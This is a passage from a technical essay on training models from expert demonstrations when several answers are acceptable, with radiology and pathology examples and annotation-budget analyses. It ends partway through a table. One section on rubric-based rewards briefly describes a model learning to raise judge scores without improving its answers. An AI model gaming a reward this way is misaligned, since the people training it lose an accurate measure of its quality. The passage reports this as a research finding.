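If maximum likelihood is used to choose among all the habits that either rule permits, the chosen habit must answer 0 on every training input. Its answers on new inputs don't affect the likelihood of the training data, and the second rule permits 1, so it may answer 1 on every new input and be wrong each time. Joshi and colleagues prove that for any number of demonstrations, there is a range of inputs wide enough that such a model is almost always wrong.

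This example shows that maximum likelihood guarantees nothing here, but it doesn't reliably predict what a real network would do. In the example, the model's answer to each input is independent of its other answers, whereas a real network carries patterns over from one input to another. A network trained only on the answer 0 would almost certainly answer 0 on a new input.

Shortening the list of habits doesn't always help. Suppose the developer assumes that experts choose evenly among the correct answers, so that each rule has only one habit. A question has 20 possible answers. Under the true rule 11 of them are correct, under a rival rule 10 are, and only one answer is correct under both. If the expert always gives that answer, its probability is 1/11 under the true rule and 1/10 under the rival. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival however many demonstrations there are, and a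 model that chooses evenly among the rival's 10 answers is right 10% of the time.

### Learning by doubling weights

In the two-rule example, 0 is the safe answer because both rules accept it. A learner could extend this idea by discarding every rule that rejects a demonstration and giving the answer that most of the remaining rules accept. It would learn eventually, but for some lists of 1,000 rules it would make at least 499 mistakes.

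Joshi and colleagues improve on this by giving the rules weights:

1. Every rule starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each new input, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer, and gives the answer with the largest total.
3. The learner sees the expert's answer and sets the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects its own.
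5. Rules that accept both answers keep their weight.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its own answer was acceptable. Suppose that, for one film, the rules that accept only "pneumonia" have a total weight of 3, those that accept only "no pneumonia" have 1, and those that accept both have 2. The learner answers "pneumonia" because the rules that accept it have a total weight of 5 (3 + 2), against 3 (1 + 2) for "no pneumonia". If the radiologist wrote "no pneumonia", the weight of the "pneumonia"-only rules drops to zero, the weight of the "no pneumonia"-only rules doubles to 2, and the weight of the rules that accept both stays at 2, so the total falls from 6 to 4.

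The proof that this learner makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes compares the total weight of all the rules with the weight of the true rule. The total starts at |R| and never rises. Doubling adds the weight of the rules that accept only the expert's answer (1 in the example), while step 3 removes at least the weight of the rules that accept only the learner's answer (3). The amount removed is at least the amount added because the learner chose the answer whose accepting rules had the largest combined weight, and rules that accept both answers count equally towards each.

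The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero. Its weight doubles whenever the learner gives an unacceptable answer, so after M mistakes it is 2^M. One rule can't weigh more than all the rules together, so 2^M ≤ |R| and M ≤ log₂ |R|. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

For a fixed archive, the developer runs through the data once and answers each new case with the weights from a randomly chosen point in the run. About log |R| / ε demonstrations are enough, however many acceptable answers each input has.

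If the expert is sometimes wrong, a gentler version of the update still works, but the number of demonstrations needed can rise to about log |R| / ε². Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, attribute this increase to having to choose one answer. In their example, only one of two answers is right, and the expert gives it slightly more than half the time. With a tolerance of 1%, the split is 52:48, and identifying the more common answer takes around 10,000 demonstrations (1/0.01²). A model that may return both answers can skip this step. They prove that, in general, allowing two or more answers reduces the number of demonstrations needed from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε. A radiologist can similarly list several possible diagnoses, although someone still has to choose among them if they call for different treatments.

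The weight-doubling algorithm isn't practical for a language model because it stores a weight for every rule. A network with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32N) rules. The logarithm of that number is only 32N, but no computer could store that many weights. Joshi and colleagues leave open which rules to consider for fine-tuning and whether an approximation of the algorithm would do better than ordinary training.

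### What a single answer leaves out

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares training on demonstrations with training on the full set of acceptable answers for each input and with training on yes-or-no feedback, in which the learner proposes an answer and finds out only whether it is acceptable.

A learner that sees only demonstrations may never resolve a question that it could settle by seeing one full set of acceptable answers, or by asking whether one particular answer is acceptable. The paper's example has three possible answers, which could stand for three antibiotics. Under all but one of the possible rules, drug 1 is acceptable for every patient, along with either drug 2 or drug 3, depending on the patient. Under the remaining rule, drugs 2 and 3 are acceptable for everyone and drug 1 for no one. If the full set for one patient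 includes drug 1, the learner can prescribe drug 1 to everybody, and if not, it can prescribe drug 2. Asking once whether drug 1 is acceptable works just as well.

But suppose the expert never prescribes drug 1. Every record then shows drug 2 or drug 3, which both kinds of rule would produce. If the remaining rule has a one-third chance of being true, each drug has a one-third chance of being wrong for a new patient, and records of other patients can't improve those odds. Drug 1 is wrong if that rule is true. Drugs 2 and 3 are each wrong half the time if it is false, so the chance that either one is wrong for the patient is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 for each drug.

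Even when demonstrations are enough to learn from, a learner can need far more of them than full sets of acceptable answers. If each input has at most k acceptable answers, the hardest problems need about (1/ε)^k demonstrations to reach an error of ε, compared with about 1/ε full sets. Ignoring constants, for k = 2 and an error of 1%, that is 10,000 demonstrations or 100 full sets.

A small version of the paper's construction shows where the difference comes from. Cases fall on a 50 by 50 grid, and each has two possible answers. Both answers are acceptable on almost every square, but answer 1 is unacceptable on about half the squares in one hidden column, and answer 2 is unacceptable on about half the squares in one hidden row. The expert's choices look like coin tosses across the whole grid, so they don't reveal the hidden row or column.

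A learner that always gives answer 1 is wrong on about 1% of cases. Demonstrations help only on the squares they cover, and it takes about 1,700 random demonstrations to cover half the grid and halve the error. If the learner instead sees the full set of acceptable answers for each case, about one set in 100 lacks answer 1, and such a set shows which column answer 1 is wrong in. The learner can then switch to answer 2 in that column and be right almost everywhere.

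This agrees with the earlier bound of log |R| / ε. The grid allows about 2^110 different rules, so at an error of 1% the bound is 110 / 0.01 = 11,000 demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues also point out that other problems, equally complex by their measure, need only about 1/ε demonstrations, so the square is a worst case.

### What carries over to medical reports

The argument is most convincing for wording. A model gains nothing by learning how often radiologists write "cardiomegaly" instead of "enlarged cardiac silhouette". One film has an enormous number of acceptable texts, so a bound of (1/ε)^k is useless for whole reports. The bound becomes relevant only if a developer first groups reports that mean the same thing, perhaps leaving two or three groups.

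For differences of opinion, each of a model's reports can meet the standard even when the reports together form a pattern that nobody would accept. The theory doesn't address this weakness. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients with disputed films have pneumonia. A model that never reports pneumonia misses all 300, although four in ten radiologists would have written the same report for each film. The radiologists report pneumonia on 60% of the films, so they would catch about 180 of the cases even if their opinions had no relation to the disease, though they would also raise about 420 false alarms.

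Similar films can also have different sets of acceptable answers, because the radiologists knew things about the patients that the model doesn't. Suppose the references for one type of film divide equally among three answers. Answers 2 and 3 might both be acceptable for two-thirds of the patients, and only answer 1 for the rest. Answer 1 would then be wrong two-thirds of the time, and each of the others one-third of the time. But the same references could have come from a group in which answer 2 or answer 3 is wrong most often, so they don't show which answer to avoid. A model that picks at random is wrong 4/9 of the time, while the best answer is wrong only 3/9 of the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error rate below 4/9 from such data.

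### Less variety after fine-tuning

If one good answer is enough, a language model can give less varied answers and still be just as useful. Fine-tuned models do give much less varied answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the original model's variety.

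| Training after the original model | Fine-tuning on answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think", 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| "Instruct", 2.2 million answers from more varied sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Word choice stayed as varied or became more varied. The models had learned to phrase the same content in many ways.

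Having one answer per prompt is probably not the main cause of the lost variety. Training with cross-entropy on single answers should reproduce the spread of opinion among their sources, and two closely related models provide little spread. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and typically regained about 40% of the lost variety when it trained on broader sources. But the study didn't vary the number of answers per prompt, and its training answers came from language models. A model trained on an archive written by hundreds of radiologists might lose much less variety.

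Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it is an improvement. Where the researchers could check the answers, they measured how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers and how much from narrowing the range of correct ones. Narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one programming test, 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, even this narrowing does no harm if the remaining answer is good.

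Losing variety matters when a developer wants to use several samples. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking a majority vote over 16 samples added 15 percentage points for the model whose correct answers were more varied, and 7 for the other. The loss is a greater concern on questions about contested values. On one set of these, the Think model lost 78% of the original variety, and the measurements can't show which views disappeared.

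Narrowing can also hold back later reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying different answers. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) changed the fine-tuning loss to preserve variety. After reinforcement learning, two models trained this way scored 2.06 and 1.20 points higher on average across eight mathematics benchmarks. The problem may grow with model size. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than their original versions, and larger models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

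One remedy is to train on several answers to each prompt. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rewrites the original answer several times and checks that the facts stay the same. This is an easy way to teach different phrasings, but every version still contains the original expert's opinion.

### Checkers and rubrics

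A more direct way to learn the acceptable set is to ask whether a given answer belongs to it. For some tasks, a program can answer. Tests can check computer code, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical argument, whatever form the answer takes. Hanneke and colleagues prove that when the number of possible answers is finite, a learner can learn exactly the same sets of rules from this yes-or-no feedback as from full acceptable sets, though it may need more examples.

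Demonstrations are still useful where a checker exists. The Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept most of their variety but solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the Think model solved 93%.

A radiology report has no comparable test. The closest substitute in ordinary work is a radiologist's correction of a model's draft. If the radiologist leaves the draft unchanged, it counts as acceptable. If the radiologist rewrites it, the draft was probably unacceptable, and the new version serves as another demonstration. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) analyses this setting, in which the learner receives one correct answer and feedback on whether its own was wrong.

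Rubrics are a substitute for a checker when answers are open-ended. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid, and a language model judges whether each criterion is met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics for questions in medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. An answer's score on these criteria was its reward in reinforcement learning.

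A rubric lets a model earn full marks with an answer unlike the reference. But a rubric based on one expert's reference can turn that expert's preferences into requirements. If the expert recommended a CT scan, the rubric may list "recommends a CT scan" as an essential criterion, even though a colleague would have repeated the X-ray in six weeks. A second expert could mark the criterion as optional, but the reference alone doesn't show that it is.

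HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing language models, avoids some of this because physicians wrote its criteria. According to *ConRub-Med* (2026), rubrics written by models still fall short of those written by experts. It tries to narrow the gap by having several models write criteria independently and keeping only those they agree on. This should remove criteria peculiar to one model, but it can't add a criterion that all the models overlook.

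The judge can also be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score for information the answer doesn't contain. Some credit remained even after the researchers deleted the relevant information. These mistakes affect training because the usual method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score higher, so one undeserved point can put a worse answer ahead of a better one. A model may then learn to raise its scores without improving its answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this problem in experiments that include medical questions, and warns that its trained models are not fit for clinical use.

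### When experts disagree about what is acceptable

All of this theory assumes one true rule for what counts as acceptable. Physicians' ratings suggest that medicine often lacks one. HealthBench includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had only two judges. Since 77% of all judgments were favourable, two physicians judging at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. That puts kappa a little under 0.4, not much higher than for pneumonia on chest films.

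Little of the variation in judgments came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas assign the other 81.8% to the individual case, but not all of that is disagreement, because it also includes differences in quality between replies.

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (odds ratio 1.01). This mildly supports the view, since it suggests that physicians can agree on what makes a good reply even when medicine has no settled answer. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better information would reduce disagreement only a little.

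Ratings can also reveal agreement that demonstrations hide. Suppose ten radiologists look at a disputed film and say which report they would write and which ones they would accept from a colleague:

| Report | Would write it | Would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6 | 7 |
| No pneumonia | 4 | 5 |
| Possible pneumonia, repeat the film if symptoms persist | 0 | 9 |

A model trained on the references would never learn to write the third report, the one most likely to satisfy whoever reads it. A developer could find that report only by asking radiologists to judge reports they hadn't written.

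The theory can accommodate some disagreement by treating each expert's standard as a separate rule. Joshi and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every rule on the list at once. Chakraborty and Ma show that a model allowed to return two or more answers can also meet every standard at once with about 1/ε demonstrations. But both guarantees compare the model with the expert who wrote the references. If a colleague would accept only 70% of those references, the model is guaranteed to satisfy that colleague only about 70% of the time.

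On some chest X-rays, one radiologist will accept only "pneumonia" and another only "no pneumonia". No report can satisfy both, so the developer again has to decide whose standard to use.

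## Whether to buy more cases or more opinions per case

After choosing the experts, a developer has to decide what they should read. Suppose the budget covers 12,000 readings of chest films, enough to read 12,000 films once or 4,000 films three times.

If disagreement is noise, 12,000 films read once are usually a better purchase than 4,000 read three times, because the model averages out readers' errors across similar films. People who want settled labels would choose the 4,000, since a panel vote needs several readings of each film. If the goal is to capture the spread of expert opinion, either purchase provides 12,000 readings, and a developer needs several per film only to learn how divided experts are about that film. A developer who models ten radiologists separately gets 1,200 readings from each either way, though having them read the same films makes it easier to compare their thresholds.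 If any acceptable answer will do, a report on a new film is usually more useful than a second report on an old one.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Say the share of radiologists who would report pneumonia on a certain type of film averages 0.6, but varies from film to film with a standard deviation of 0.2. A developer who estimates the average from n films with m readings each gets an error with this variance:

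variance = 0.04/n + 0.20/(nm)

The first term comes from differences between films and the second from differences between readings of the same film. The second term is the same for both options because nm is 12,000 in each, but the first is three times as large with 4,000 films. Reading 4,000 films three times is equivalent to reading 9,000 films once, so it wastes a quarter of the budget. The waste would be smaller if the films were more alike, and larger if readers agreed more.

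### A direct test with 12,000 labels

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tried both buying more examples and buying more labels per example on four language tasks. They also tried labeling 10,000 examples once, training a model, and then buying two more labels for the 1,000 examples with the highest loss. The table gives average scores across the models they trained.

| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times, majority vote | 10,000 labelled once, 1,000 rechecked |
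|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

The majority vote did worst on every task. Voting probably caused some of that shortfall by reducing 12,000 labels to 4,000. Chen and colleagues didn't test a model trained on all three votes separately.

Rechecking beat single labels on all four tasks, but by less than the usual variation between training runs. The gain also depended on choosing the right examples. When the researchers rechecked 1,000 at random, one of their models did worse than with single labels on every task. On the sentiment task, 57% of the examples the model flagged had a wrong label by the dataset's standard.

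The third plan is the closest to what a hospital could do, because its archive already holds one report per film and any further reading it buys is a second opinion. But when a film has a high loss, its original report may be a defensible minority opinion rather than an error, and two more readers would usually outvote it. A developer who cares about the spread of expert opinion should therefore keep all three readings rather than only the majority view.

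### Finding unreliable readers from single labels

One reason to buy repeated labels is to find out which experts are unreliable. Dawid and Skene's method can't do this with only one label per case, and instead estimates every expert's error rate as zero.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, use the model's predictions as the missing second opinion:

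1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the model's predictions for the same examples, and build the worker's error table from the differences.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each answer for every example, then retrain the model with those probabilities as weights in the loss.

For example, half the workers might always be right while the other half guess between two answers. If the first model is right 90% of the time, it agrees with the reliable workers on about 90% of their examples and with the guessers on about 50%. After a hundred labels each, the two groups are easy to tell apart. The guessers' labels then count equally for both answers, so they no longer affect training.

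The method fails if the model memorises its training labels, because its predictions then match every worker's labels. It assumes that a worker's error rates depend only on the true answer, not on how hard the example is. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it also treats legitimate disagreement as error.

Khetan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's extra error when there are two possible answers. With a fixed number of labels and r labels per example, the limit is proportional to:

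√r / (1 − 2β)

Here β is the average probability that an example's labels, taken together, still give to the wrong answer. Buying more labels per example lowers β but raises √r, because the budget covers fewer examples. If all workers are equally accurate, the formula gives these values, where lower is better:

| Accuracy of each worker | One label per example | Three labels per example |
|---|---|---|
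| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |

This is the source of Khetan and colleagues' rule that labelling each example once is best when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. Below that level, the formula favours repeated labels, but it gives only an upper limit on the error. In the experiments, single labels gave better results even at much lower accuracy. In a test with ten classes of photographs, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, for an average accuracy of 28%. Khetan and colleagues' method still did best with one label per photograph. A more standard method, which estimated workers' reliability without using the model's predictions, improved as the number of labels per photograph rose from one to five.

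On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers distributed 1.2 million simulated labels in different ways, ranging from one label on each of 1.2 million photographs to nine on each of about 133,000. One label per photograph gave the lowest error. The simulated workers could confuse each class with only a few others, which made their error tables much easier to learn.

The test on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, is more convincing because it used real workers' labels for the objects in each picture. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, one annotation per picture again worked best. With all nine workers' annotations for every picture, the method reached an F1 of 0.451, compared with 0.433 for majority votes and 0.512 for the dataset's final labels.

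The 82.5% threshold is at most a rough guide for medicine. The breast pathologists met it for every diagnosis except atypia, where they matched the specialists only 48% of the time. Three opinions per case wouldn't make the atypia labels more accurate, because a majority vote improves accuracy only when each reader is right more than half the time.

### One pathologist or several on the same slides

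*How Many Annotators Do We Need?* (Wilm, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) measured what extra opinions add when the number of slides stays the same. Twelve veterinary pathologists each marked the dividing cells, called mitotic figures, on 50 slides of a skin tumour in dogs. Their totals ranged from 1,324 to 4,412 cells. The researchers trained networks on 35 of the slides, using either one pathologist's marks or the majority vote of several (always an odd number, to avoid ties). They scored the networks on ten other slides against the majority vote of all twelve pathologists.

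| Pathologists | Median F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 0.769 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.729 | 0.777 |
| 7 | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| 9 | 0.763 | 0.745 | 0.771 |
| 11 | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.769 |

Going from one pathologist to three raised the median by only 0.024 but raised the worst result by 0.103. The main benefit was protection against hiring one pathologist with unusual habits. Going from three to eleven added another 0.013 to the median and took nearly four times the work.

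The study doesn't settle the budget question, because three pathologists cost three times as much as one and the researchers never tried spending that money on more slides. They also didn't try dividing the 35 slides among three pathologists, which would have cost no more than hiring one and might have provided some of the same protection. An archive where each film has one report, written by one of many radiologists, is closer to that untested arrangement than to the first row of the table. The scoring also favoured larger groups, because the pathologists who voted on the training labels helped set the reference for the test slides.

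### When the developer wants the spread

The argument for collecting several opinions per case is stronger when a model has to reproduce how experts disagree. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) compared training on a large set of sentence pairs with one label each against replacing 5,000 of those pairs with 500 that had ten labels each. The total number of labels stayed the same, and the model trained on the ten-label pairs last. On one test set, the replacement reduced the KL divergence from the answers of 100 annotators from 0.799 to 0.180 and raised accuracy against their majority answer from 60.4% to 69.1%.

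Only part of this improvement came from having ten labels per pair. The 500 pairs came from the same collection as the test pairs, so the model also learned about that kind of pair and that group of annotators. Accuracy against the test pairs' older labels, which came from other annotators, fell from 67.0% to 64.6%. A fairer comparison would have included 5,000 singly labelled pairs from that same collection.

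*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used the same collection to measure how many opinions per pair a model needs. Kohli trained models on soft labels from 3 to 100 annotators. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-annotator soft labels the models achieved with each number of annotators.

| Annotators per pair | Matching the annotators' distribution | Predicting which pairs divide annotators |
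|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three opinions are enough to roughly estimate the most popular answer's share, which largely determines the first measure. To tell a disputed pair from a clear one, the model also has to learn how common the minority answers are. Label smoothing, which requires no extra opinions, achieved 57% of the improvement on the first measure and almost none on the second. So a developer who only wants less overconfident probabilities may not need to buy extra opinions. Kohli kept the same pairs throughout, so the results don't show how to divide a fixed budget between pairs and annotators.

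Additional opinions on the same case quickly become less useful. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted one annotator's judgment of the emotion in a line of dialogue from other annotators' judgments. In one dataset, knowing one other person's answer reduced the loss by 0.583, and a second answer reduced it by another 0.221. Across the three datasets, the second answer reduced the loss by 32% to 38% as much as the first. At the first dataset's rates, the total reduction in loss from 8,000 answers would be 45% larger with one answer on each of 8,000 lines than with two on each of 4,000.

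Buying extra opinions only where experts are likely to disagree might be more efficient, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests. But the paper's models predicted disagreement only moderately well and often underestimated it on items where people took opposing sides. A developer who relied on such predictions would buy too few opinions on some of the most divisive cases.

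### Labels for a test set

Developers face the same choice with test sets, and many pay for several labels per case to get a reliable answer key. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that this is usually a mistake when the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers.

If two classifiers are right on 81% and 80% of films, and radiologists' labels are right 80% of the time, the wrong labels reduce the average difference between the classifiers' scores from 1 percentage point to 0.6. A majority vote of three radiologists is right on 89.6% of films, which raises the average difference to 0.79 points, or 1.32 times as much. But the same budget covers three times as many films if each is labelled once, which reduces the random variation in the difference by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73. If all errors are independent, the better classifier scores higher about 88% of the time on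 12,000 films labelled once and 81% of the time on 4,000 films labelled three times.

For any label accuracy q, voting among three people multiplies the average difference by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Dorner and Hardt prove that single labels also beat larger panels once the budget is big enough. They checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets, and found no exceptions apart from apparent rounding errors.

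The proof assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong, that extra cases cost little, and that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. The last assumption could fail in a hospital, where a model trained on a few radiologists' reports may copy their mistakes and gain an unfair advantage if the same radiologists label the test films. A vote can then help by removing mistakes that most of the panel doesn't share. Dorner and Hardt also define the right answer as the one most annotators would give, so their result is about ranking models by how well they match majority opinion. It doesn't apply to a developer who needs to know a model's exact accuracy.

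Real ratings provide some support for buying more cases. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

More opinions per case can be worth buying when the test compares distributions of answers. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used patterns of disagreement from five real datasets to simulate two models, one that answered just as the annotators did and one with added noise. They then looked for the fewest ratings that could distinguish the models. When they scored only the top answer, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five datasets. When they compared the full shares of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also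 finds that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible at a fixed cost.

These large numbers are a poor guide to designing a real test set. For toxic comments, the best design in Pandita and colleagues' simulation used 1,000 ratings at 120 per item, which covers only about eight comments. Eight chest films couldn't represent the range of patients a hospital sees. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the annotators did, so some of the benefit came from sampling the models more often, which is cheap. For the same comparison, between one and eight ratings per item worked best when the designs were judged by confidence interval width instead of p-values.

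### Dividing the 12,000 readings

If a model only has to give the most common answer, nearly all the readings should go to new films. The same is true for calibration, provided the developer trains on separate readings rather than votes. Single readings are also enough to test calibration. For both purposes, the case for repeated readings is stronger when suitable films are scarce, as they may be for a rare disease.

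A developer who wants to know how experts differ needs the same experts to read the same films. The number of films needed depends on the source of the disagreement, which varies between tasks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI* and traced disagreement more to annotators' stable habits than to the difficulty of the pairs, but in the HealthBench ratings, physicians' identities explained very little of the disagreement. If stable habits dominate, a modest set of shared films can reveal them, but if experts divide differently on each film, the developer needs many opinions on every film of interest. For measuring how polarised opinion is, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) puts the useful maximum at about 20 opinions per item.

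Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for a small sample before labelling at scale, partly to find flaws in the instructions. Ten radiologists could all read the same 200 films, which would use 2,000 of the 12,000 readings. The other 10,000 would go to new films. Having fewer singly read films would increase the random error by less than 10%.

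## What a second opinion reveals that a single one cannot

New films may be the better purchase for most of the 12,000 readings, but no number of single readings can explain why the answers differ. Suppose a model can't tell a group of films apart, and 60% of the single readings in the group report pneumonia. At least three situations would produce that figure:

1. Every radiologist is undecided about every film and reports pneumonia 60% of the time.
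2. Radiologists fall into fixed camps. Six in ten always report pneumonia on these films and four in ten never do.
3. The model misses a detail that every radiologist sees. All of them report pneumonia on 60% of the films, and none of them do on the rest.

The table shows how often two readings of the same film would agree, if the readers come from a large pool.

| Situation | Single readings that report pneumonia | Two different readers agree | One reader agrees with own earlier reading |
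|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided radiologists | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Fixed camps | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Missed detail | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A second radiologist's reading helps show whether the model is missing a detail or the radiologists themselves disagree. If they disagree, having one of them reread the same films shows whether they consistently read them differently or are undecided. Sharper images, more training data or the patient's history might supply a missed detail. If the radiologists consistently differ, someone has to choose a threshold. If every radiologist is undecided, the patient may need another test.

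Most of the five views fit a missed detail poorly. The noise view would treat the 400 minority reports as errors, although all of them were right. The view that any acceptable answer is enough would allow either report for a given film, although no radiologist would write both. The spread view would aim for 0.6, which isn't the spread of opinion on any film. Separate models of the radiologists would all give the same 0.6, and a panel would have nothing to discuss.

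Real archives probably mix all three. Suppose two different readers both report pneumonia on 45% of the films, and one reader who rereads them reports it both times on 54%. The variance of a single reading is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it divides as follows:

- 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09 comes from differences between films that the model misses.
- 0.54 − 0.45 = 0.09 comes from lasting differences between radiologists.
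- 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 comes from radiologists who change their minds.

Differences between films that the model has not learned to detect therefore account for 0.09 / 0.24 = 37.5% of the variance. This is also the kappa between the two readers, who agree on 70% of the films when chance would give 52%. The higher the kappa among films that the model scores alike, the more the model has left to learn, until at zero it has already captured everything the readers agree on.

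One person's changes of mind can be systematic. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments more than once and label each segment's function in the story. The expert's readings followed much the same sequence of functions, but offset by one step. This is weak evidence because it comes from one reader and three texts, but a radiologist whose threshold drifts would also look undecided in the table.

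### Why single readings can't separate these situations

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't. If the model can't distinguish the scans and each has one label, the labels split evenly in both situations. Researchers call ambiguity in the case itself *aleatoric uncertainty* and uncertainty from the model's inability to distinguish cases *epistemic uncertainty*, and ordinary calibration checks only the total of the two.

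Models often get around the lack of a second opinion by comparing similar cases. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that typical models report high aleatoric uncertainty when labels vary between almost identical inputs. That is reasonable if expert opinion changes little between such inputs, but it changes a lot when a detail is missed.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for measurements. For the nodule that 60% of radiologists would measure at 8 mm and 40% at 14 mm, the variance of a single measurement is 0.24 × 6² = 8.64. If all the nodules in a group divide radiologists this way, two independent measurements of the same nodule have a covariance of zero. If instead radiologists agree on every nodule but the model can't tell the small ones from the large ones, the covariance is 8.64.

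If a developer has only one measurement per nodule and enters it twice, the duplicate contains no information about what a second radiologist would have written. Foglia and colleagues show that the covariance between the two entries then equals the total variance, 8.64, whatever caused that variance.

### Training a model on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the comparison of two readers into a training method. A student who doesn't know an answer gains by looking at a neighbour's paper, while a student who knows it gains nothing. The researchers train a model to predict one expert's answer, and then to predict a second expert's answer after seeing the first. The loss for each case is ordinary cross-entropy on both answers:

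loss = −log q(y₁|x) − log q(y₂|y₁, x)

Once trained, the model needs no second reader. The developer gets the model's probability q for an answer, then feeds that answer back as if an expert had given it and gets a new probability q′ for the same answer. The variance due to what the model has not learned is q(q′ − q), and the ratio q/q′ measures confidence.

| Situation | Probability of pneumonia | After seeing one "pneumonia" report | Variance from ignorance | Confidence |
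|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided radiologists or fixed camps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| The mixed example | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| Missed detail | 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

If the model is calibrated on pairs, one minus the confidence is an upper limit on how often it gives an answer that no expert would have given. When the model has missed a detail, the limit is 40%, which is exactly how often "pneumonia" would be wrong. The variance also limits how far the model's probability can be from the experts' actual split. If a model gives 0.6 with a variance of 0.0005, then on at least 95% of such films the share of radiologists who would report pneumonia is within √(0.0005 / 0.05) = 0.1 of 0.6.

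The two answers have to come from different, randomly chosen experts. Suppose radiologists are split into fixed camps. If the same radiologist gave both answers, the second would always repeat the first, and the disagreement between camps would look like a missed detail.

### Tests on photographs, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, whose photographs have at least 50 labels each. They trained models on random pairs of labels, gave the other methods the same labels as separate examples, and checked whether each model's estimate of its own squared error matched the actual error. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each photograph.

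| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
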